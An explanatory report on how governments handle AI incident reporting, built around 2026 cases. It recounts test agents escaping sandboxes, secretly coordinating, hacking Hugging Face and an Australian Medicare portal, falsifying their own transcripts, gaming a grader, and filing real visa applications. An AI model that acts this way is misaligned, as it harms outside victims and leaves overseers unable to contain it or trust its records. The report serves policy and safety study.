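# Government coordination of AI incident reporting and response

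## What AI incident reporting and response are, and why governments want them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. Some definitions also include events that could have led to harm but did not. AI incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority, usually a government body, of such an event. Incident response means detecting the event, containing it, investigating its cause and recovering from it. The European Union included a reporting duty in its AI Act in 2024, and California passed one in 2025. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that happen while companies train and test AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with tools, such as browsing the web or running code.

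Events in 2026 made AI incident reporting and response urgent. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara describes how AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and hacked at least one major technology company. The public learned of these events from independent researchers, AI firms, the breached companies, and government evaluators. Kara does not list mandatory reports to regulators among the sources, although several jurisdictions already required them. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), while governments demanded change.

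### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response by when they happen, which way the information travels and what they are for. People often use the three terms interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

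Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge in which developers, researchers, governments and civil society all give and receive. It does not need an event to trigger it. For example, a developer that discovers a new way around its model's safeguards might tell its competitors before anyone has used it. The purpose is prevention. The exchange depends on trust, because companies stop contributing once they fear that what they share will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial loss.

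Incident reporting starts when an event meets a reporting threshold, the legal test for whether a company must report. The information goes one way, from the company to the authority, within a set period after the event. A law or an order usually requires the report, though a company may also file one voluntarily. The authority learns what is going wrong in the industry and gains some means of overseeing it.

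Incident response is the real-time work of containing and repairing the damage once somebody has identified a problem. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff normally lead it. Forensic consultants and outside lawyers may join them, and in serious cases government agencies may too, so information flows between these groups in whatever direction is needed.

The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to act on reports. A government office that receives notice of a runaway agent on a Friday evening needs someone available who can understand it and knows whom to call. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, found a related gap in American state laws, which require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep.

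### What counts as an incident

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing definitions. The OECD's definition covers an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms it lists are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

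The AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts submissions from anyone, defines an incident more loosely, as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is "implicated". Its editors can therefore record an event based on an allegation, whereas the OECD definition requires that an AI system led to actual harm. They can also record near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

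Legislators have mostly avoided the general term "AI incident" and defined narrower categories that must be reported. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act is one that has already caused harm. California's "critical safety incident" is also mostly about harm, but it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

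A case Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how the definition of an incident affects what gets counted. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. The case involved no clear harm in the OECD's sense, so it probably wasn't an incident under that definition. The AI Incident Database's editors could reasonably log it as a near harm. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved both whether to log such a case as one event or twenty and how to count a single model's failure when it recurs across many separate deployments.

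The people who design reporting rules also disagree about near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, because a broad mandatory trigger would bury serious reports under trivial ones and make companies warier of sharing early warnings. Kara recommends that mandatory regimes include them, because a future event could reveal an important safety failure without meeting the threshold. The Forum's member companies would have to file the extra reports, so there is reason to read its advice with some care, though an agency with few staff would also worry about the volume.

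### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The American guidance of October 2026 has a category that fits the visa applications much better. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks and critical infrastructure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or to ensure human oversight. An occurrence can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. One that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent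 risk of one is a control near miss.

US law has an older category, the cybersecurity incident, which covers occurrences that jeopardise, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, as well as violations of security law and policy. The agencies call an event a control incident when the AI system is the source of the problem, and a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to causes both. But an agent can exceed its limits without attacking any computer, such as by moving machinery, writing to outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

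In this definition, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide a command on a web page telling any agent that reads it to send out private files. If an agent obeys, the agencies count its action as instructed, and so do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model in which someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

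The agencies state this rule without much argument, but Hoefer gives a reason for it. A jailbreak, in which a person gets a model past its safeguards, may produce the same headline as an agent that crosses a boundary by itself, but only in the jailbreak is someone trying to make the system misbehave. The remedies also differ. After an attack, investigators look for the attacker and the weakness they exploited, which is established cybersecurity work. After a control incident, they have to find out why the model acted as it did and whether it would do so again without an attacker. Investigators may not know at first whether the agent had read a hostile instruction, so they may have to investigate before they can classify the incident, but the people affected should be warned before then.

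The "super intelligence" in the guidance's title is the federal government's current name for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, as Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump explained that "it's not artificial, it's super", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. Elsewhere the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect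 that surpasses human abilities, but the guidance's "SI agents" are ordinary AI agents, each a generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. Likewise, an "SI control incident" is an AI control incident.

### The kinds of event that might need a report

Control incidents are only one kind of AI incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes a broad division between attacks on AI systems and harm that results from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works for the US intelligence agencies, instead separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures. The two schemes differ on a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a crime, because he acts intentionally but does not attack the AI system. Finer categories are more useful for reporting.

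| Kind of event | Part played by the AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control failure | It exceeds its operator's limits, and nobody directed it to | A model in testing files 20 real visa applications |
| Misuse | It serves as a person's tool | A state's hackers run offensive operations through several accounts with an AI provider |
| Theft of model weights | It is the thing stolen | An intruder copies the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and can then run it without the developer's monitoring |
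| Malfunction in a critical service | It fails at a job that others depend on | Software that helps balance an electricity grid gives a wrong output, and the supply fails |
| Harm to individuals | It gives a person damaging output | A chatbot encourages a user's delusions or self-harm |

The visa applications are a real case, and the other rows are illustrations, most of them adapted from scenarios that Raunak and Cihon listed. The incidents can overlap, since a thief who steals a model's weights may go on to misuse the model. They also differ in who is likely to notice them and which part of government can help, which makes coordination difficult even before anyone has written a reporting rule. A security agency can advise on stolen weights but can do little for the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot. An energy regulator may be the first authority to learn of a grid failure but not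 know that an AI system was involved.

### Why governments want reports

The first reason for incident reporting is that testing before release cannot find every failure. Developers evaluate a model and hire people to attack it, but they can test only for failures they have thought of. Sidhu and colleagues write that surprises after release can come from behaviour that emerges only in use, from attacks, and from uses that nobody anticipated. Automated monitoring of a released system catches some of these problems but not all. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the cases.

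The developer holds the records of what its agent did, so it is often the first to learn of a failure and sometimes the only party able to connect a strange event with an AI system. The harm may fall on somebody with no relationship to the company. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, and which Hoefer recounts, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. Until then, the company held information that could have explained where the tip came from. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit, which is the usual argument for making reporting a legal duty.

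A failure at one company may also exist at others. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, other developers quickly identified similar incidents of their own. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed these incidents. This is fairly strong evidence that reports are valuable, because a single disclosure showed other companies what to look for, and they found it in records they already had.

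Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and could have been prevented by following cybersecurity standards that are years old, and that no model had outsmarted the people overseeing it. If Thallam is right, the incidents are weaker evidence of the dangers of advanced AI than the headlines suggested. There would still be a case for reporting, because a shared record would reveal patterns such as several well-funded companies making the same elementary mistake, and Thallam thinks that Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime. The federal definition does not depend on whether Thallam is right either, since the agencies list an agent's exploitation of a weakness "introduced by human error" among their examples of what a control incident may involve.

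Governments also want evidence to base rules on. Hoefer argues that a body of reports can show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm. Evaluators could then test for things models have actually done, insurers could learn which precautions reduce risk, and courts could more easily tell a foreseeable failure from a new one. The US government's AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quoted to their workshop, gives a simpler reason based on emergency planning: if AI systems fail, the effects on critical services should be small and the response immediate.

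Collecting reports achieves none of this unless someone analyses them and they contain the information the analysis needs. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on what information to collect. The European Commission's template focuses on identifying the product, down to serial numbers and software versions. The OECD asks more about the setting in which people used the system, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want detailed technical documentation.

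### What a report is for

Cybersecurity regulators demanded incident reports without first agreeing on their use, which left companies with fragmented requirements. The US government found that 22 federal agencies required cyber incident reports, that companies faced 13 separate forms and 10 websites, and that only three agencies accepted another agency's form. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that attempts to harmonise these demands will never succeed until governments work out which actions and decisions the information is meant to drive. Those decisions should determine the deadline for a report and the fields on the form. An agency that doesn't know which decision depends on a report has no basis for choosing between a six-hour deadline, as India sets for cyber incidents, and a deadline of a month.

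Existing cyber rules serve different purposes. State data breach laws inform consumers so they can guard against identity theft, while most federal requirements inform regulators who manage risk, as DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) explains. A single event can trigger both kinds of requirement, as Miller (2021) testified to a US House committee. Companies may also owe a public disclosure to investors under Securities and Exchange Commission rules and a confidential report to CISA, on different timetables and in slightly different language. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, called that combination "a recipe for dysfunction" in The Record's *Easterly*, while acknowledging that the two regimes serve different purposes.

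Healey writes about cyber incidents, but his principle also applies to AI, as the false police tip illustrates. To serve the purpose of warning the victim, the Philadelphia police needed to be told, in one sentence, that the tip was false and that an AI model had sent it. The warning should go directly to them within hours of the discovery, since a filing with a regulator in another state would not have helped. They did not need to know why the model had sent the tip, and a company that waited to understand the cause would have defeated the point of the warning.

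A report meant to teach other developers has nearly the opposite requirements. Those developers would want to know what instructions the model received, what it did and in what order, how it was able to contact a real police department, and why monitoring took so long to detect this. Answering these questions takes weeks, and the Forum warns that deadlines based on having a finished analysis of the cause produce premature and unreliable reports. But the report could leave out the police department's name and perhaps even the developer's, and it would be just as instructive if the tip had never been delivered.

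To enforce a rule, a regulator needs names and dates. It has to establish which duty applied, when the company discovered the event, what its engineers knew at the time and whether it gave notice on schedule. The deadline has to be fixed and short enough to be useful, because an official cannot prove that a company was late if the rule only requires a report "when ready". The company will want a lawyer to read every line of the report before it goes out. Hoefer notes that a candid account of which safeguards fell short can help prevent the next incident, but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Kara therefore proposes that governments pilot safe harbours, which are rules that limit the legal penalties a company risks by reporting.

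One form with one deadline will serve these purposes badly, but a company need not start afresh for each of them. The *Framework for Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), a proposal to CISA from a group of industry organisations, suggests that the agency begin by identifying the purposes of reporting, since it can serve several at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's edition of the same proposal, the *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2022), arranges the questions in layers, with general facts for every incident, further questions that depend on its type, and technical detail that CISA could make optional. The European Commission staggers its questions over time, asking at first only for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaving the definitive cause to a final report.

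No arrangement of reporting forms would have shortened the longest delay in the Philadelphia case, the roughly two months between the tip and Anthropic's discovery of it. The police heard perhaps a week or two after that, so a strict deadline running from discovery would have brought the warning forward only by days.

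## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and a week passed before OpenAI realised they were its own. Under the US agencies' October definitions, this was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

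OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to see the most the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. They could install software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers and that could reach the internet. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI found that the agents had got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They had also used it to leave one another notes, although OpenAI meant them to work separately.

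### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The date Hugging Face locked the agents out comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange notes through Artifactory and reach the internet | A team inside OpenAI sees some of this |
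| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym agents and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings Artifactory down, and OpenAI rebuilds it | OpenAI's security team, and JFrog, which OpenAI tells about a software flaw |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents regain access to the internet | OpenAI does not notice |
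| 10–13 July | Agents find leaked Hugging Face credentials and take over parts of its systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown | The public; Hugging Face has also told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security team, which begins stopping the tests |
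| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both realise they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public |

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, and that the company did not know which model the system used. Its own AI-assisted monitoring had alerted it to the intrusion. Staff first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own machines. A government response team that planned to use commercial AI for this kind of analysis could have its requests blocked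 too, and would benefit from arranging access in advance.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.) When the alert came on the 19th, nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in, and had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

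A routine request about credentials therefore led to the identification. If Hugging Face already had the server's name by 16 July, a trusted body that could pass such clues to the large developers might have found the source up to four days earlier. Those days also mattered to OpenAI, because agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage between the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and the first steps to stop the tests about five and a half hours later.

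OpenAI (2026) wrote in announcing its involvement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had stopped the break-in six days before the alert. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack. A week after its first statement, OpenAI said the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack.

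By 16 July Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though it could not yet say who the intruder was. OpenAI's technical report dates its contacts with Hugging Face and JFrog but mentions no notice to any government, and neither company's account shows OpenAI telling any authority in July. California later found that its law had not required a report, and the case also became the subject of an EU inquiry.

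### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed when the technical report came out. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, on-call staff worked out that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. Rebuilding it erased the messages, but within about three days the agents had found a new way to the internet and set up a new board.

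The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore worked, but staff mishandled the information.

On 6 July, a day after finding the compromise, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory, following security researchers' long-standing custom of privately warning the maker of faulty software. OpenAI had no such routine for the more alarming discovery that a group of agents had found the flaw themselves and used it to take over an internal service. It later wrote that behaviour like this does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident.

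A reporting rule that depended on harm to outsiders would probably not have required OpenAI to report anything on 5 July. The October definition of a control incident, had it existed then, would very likely have covered the takeover of Artifactory, even though the damage stayed inside the company. A report then would have reached an authority several days before the agents entered Hugging Face, though it is unclear whether the authority could have read it and acted in time.

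The agents' contact with Hugging Face also began earlier than the first accounts suggested. OpenAI's statement of 21 July describes only the July intrusion, and Willison's timeline lists no earlier contact. HiddenLayer, a security company, searched publicly accessible repositories without help from the companies involved and found working records from "earlier runs of the same agent lineage". Those runs did not necessarily involve attacks, but OpenAI's technical report confirms that its agents had misused Hugging Face accounts in May. On 13 May an agent used a leaked access token to look for a missing file. On 26 May other agents found six leaked tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a relay on the platform through which they could reach the web.

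OpenAI found no evidence connecting the relay to the July break-in, and the agents that built it were working on an unrelated research task. But two months before the break-in, OpenAI's agents had twice used other people's credentials on Hugging Face. The technical report does not record anyone telling Hugging Face at the time.

### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI commissioned and ran the first inquiry. Its investigators had the company's monitoring records, the preserved contents of Artifactory, the files the agents had left on outside services, and the models' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). They also reviewed millions of records from past training and testing. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked the key findings, and Hugging Face supplied its own evidence.

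OpenAI attributed the incident to an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded bad habits. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely.

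OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chains of thought of many of its models, but it did not use them in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI revised the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

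For that reason, the new rules for staff may matter more than the new monitors. When a severe alert arrives, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond and who can stop a run or allow it to restart. Its other changes include tighter limits on network access, with two independent layers of isolation for high-risk work. They also include training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is broken.

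The technical report describes what staff did about the early warnings but hardly explains why. It concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to misbehaviour in training and testing. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should have" done so.

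### METR's outside investigation

OpenAI also invited outside researchers, agreeing terms on 29 July with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over the following weeks. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

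METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but mostly carried on. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

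In July, OpenAI had said the models were after the answers to the test, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to disqualify any answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that grader, so hiding the answers better would have done little to prevent the attack. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

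METR's most troubling finding for future investigators is that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the record of a command or its output differ from what really happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two findings are compatible if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not address the question.

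The material was far too much for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. METR still considers the main findings sound but is less confident in them than in its understanding of simpler incidents.

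METR proposed no list of fixes because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's planned changes. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the period for study as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR had published a proposal just before the agreement for developers to log incidents of this kind and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. The terms left out three topics from that proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

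### Whether voluntary investigation is enough

Supporters of voluntary investigation can point to how much OpenAI cooperated with METR. METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, whereas a company under legal compulsion might have sent lawyers to every interview. METR arrived nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, while OpenAI was still conducting its own inquiry, and within a month METR had published findings that changed the understanding of the case.

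But the quality of the findings depended on how much data OpenAI chose to release. It supplied about 80 transcripts for the first visit, then 200 more. On 3 August METR asked for a broader collection but offered to proceed without one if its report described the gaps, and OpenAI accepted that offer. METR then traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them and found that most of those agents were missing from its data. OpenAI repeated the exercise, estimated that METR had seen about 30% of the activity, and invited the researchers back for a third visit with a nearly complete set. They discovered only on that visit that agents had successfully altered transcripts. METR would have missed this if the investigation had lasted the two days originally planned.

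OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers also wrote that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern had influenced their decisions on drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back, which is one argument for the proposals to make independent investigation compulsory.

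OpenAI also decided when to release the details. Three days after the first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details of the hack, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. It published the report five weeks after the announcement. Until then, other developers with similar test environments had to check for failures of their own with only a partial description of what to look for.

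This case suggests that voluntary investigation can explain what AI agents did and, to a fair extent, why. It has explained much less about the company's decisions. METR did not examine why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why the observations in May never reached the people who needed them. A government trying to prevent a repeat would want those answers, which remain with OpenAI, at least as much as it would want to know why the agents acted as they did.

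### When developer, tester and victim are different organisations

OpenAI had run the ExploitGym test itself, so one company held the records of both the model and the test environment. In several other cases an outside firm had set up the test. Anthropic searched its past evaluations after OpenAI's announcement and found three in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' live systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests*. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Meta had told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name.

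The Philadelphia Inquirer found that Meta and Anthropic both traced their cases to Irregular, a contractor that had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during a test with Irregular. Irregular said that it had resolved the problems and that no sophisticated escape had taken place.

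Google's case involved the same division of roles. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems while an outside laboratory was testing it. A full account would need information from Google as the model's developer, the laboratory as its tester and the three companies as the victims.

If only victims had to report intrusions, an authority would never hear about the ones victims fail to notice, such as two of Anthropic's three intrusions. Even a victim as alert as Hugging Face may be unable to identify the model or tell whether an attacker was directing it.

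The tester is better placed to find a fault in the test environment, and a tester with several clients can see when the same fault affects them all. Separate reports from Meta and Anthropic might have looked like unrelated failures, even though a single contractor's mistake was behind both. An early report from Irregular might have let its other clients check their own tests. But a tester's income comes from the developers it would be reporting on. It may also lack the training records and other material needed to explain why a model kept going after it reached a real company.

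The developer is the best choice to file the main report because it can look for the same behaviour in other tests, can withdraw the model if necessary, and remains responsible for the model whichever contractor it hires. The tester should have to file a shorter report on the test environment under the same case number, so that an authority does not count one event twice. Whichever organisation discovers the intrusion first should warn the victim without waiting for either report. A developer and its tester can agree in their contract, before the test begins, who will give that warning.

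A single incident may require several notifications. While breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They also stored stolen material in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI has not named. Modal confirmed that nobody had compromised its platform, but its customer still needed to know about the takeover.

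## The Medicare portal breach and telling a foreign government

In June 2026, about three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an AI agent that OpenAI was running for research broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to tell the agency in charge of the site. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the Australian public on 24 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

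The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with figures on Australia's universal health scheme. Services Australia, the federal agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of a public product to research government spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

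Albanese told reporters in New York that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent and that the agent looked for ways around the blocks (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI later explained to Services Australia that the model, without logging in, had sent commands through the portal's public page and got the server to carry them out. The model read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

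The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but apparently nothing about individual patients. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, said the data were aggregated medical statistics and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Albanese was more careful, saying that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of Services Australia's network and that a forensic investigation was continuing with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber and electronic intelligence agency.

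Marles also said the system had not been "in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with an outsider running commands on the server and writing a file to it. The consequences were small mainly because the server held little of value and the agent was looking for spending figures.

OpenAI's agents had also reached the state government websites of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). OpenAI decided that the episode at the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". But the timeline from the tabled documents shows the agent trying to get non-public data there. A failed attempt like this is a near miss, and the institute could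 have checked its own records if somebody had told it. By early October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents.

### How the news reached the prime minister

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its billions of past training and evaluation runs. The table shows how the news travelled from there. It draws on the tabled documents, Albanese's account, and Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

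| Date in Australia (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | They begin testing whether the flaw is real, and their chief alerts other technology executives in the agency |
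| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and notify the Signals Directorate |
| About 18 September | Services Australia tells its minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute have all heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

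The email ran to five paragraphs, described a "security vulnerability" and ended with "Best". It offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody at Services Australia took up the offer for 12 days. Staff treated the email much as they would any stranger's report of a software flaw. They checked that the flaw existed, worked on closing it and informed the technical experts. This was reasonable for a bug report, but people who report bugs have usually only noticed a flaw, and OpenAI's own system had already exploited this one.

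The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the government's handling of the case. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also found that the government had tested its procedures well against malicious hacking but had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early. The review deserves some credit for acknowledging these failings, since Services Australia and the Signals Directorate, whose conduct it examined, took part in it.

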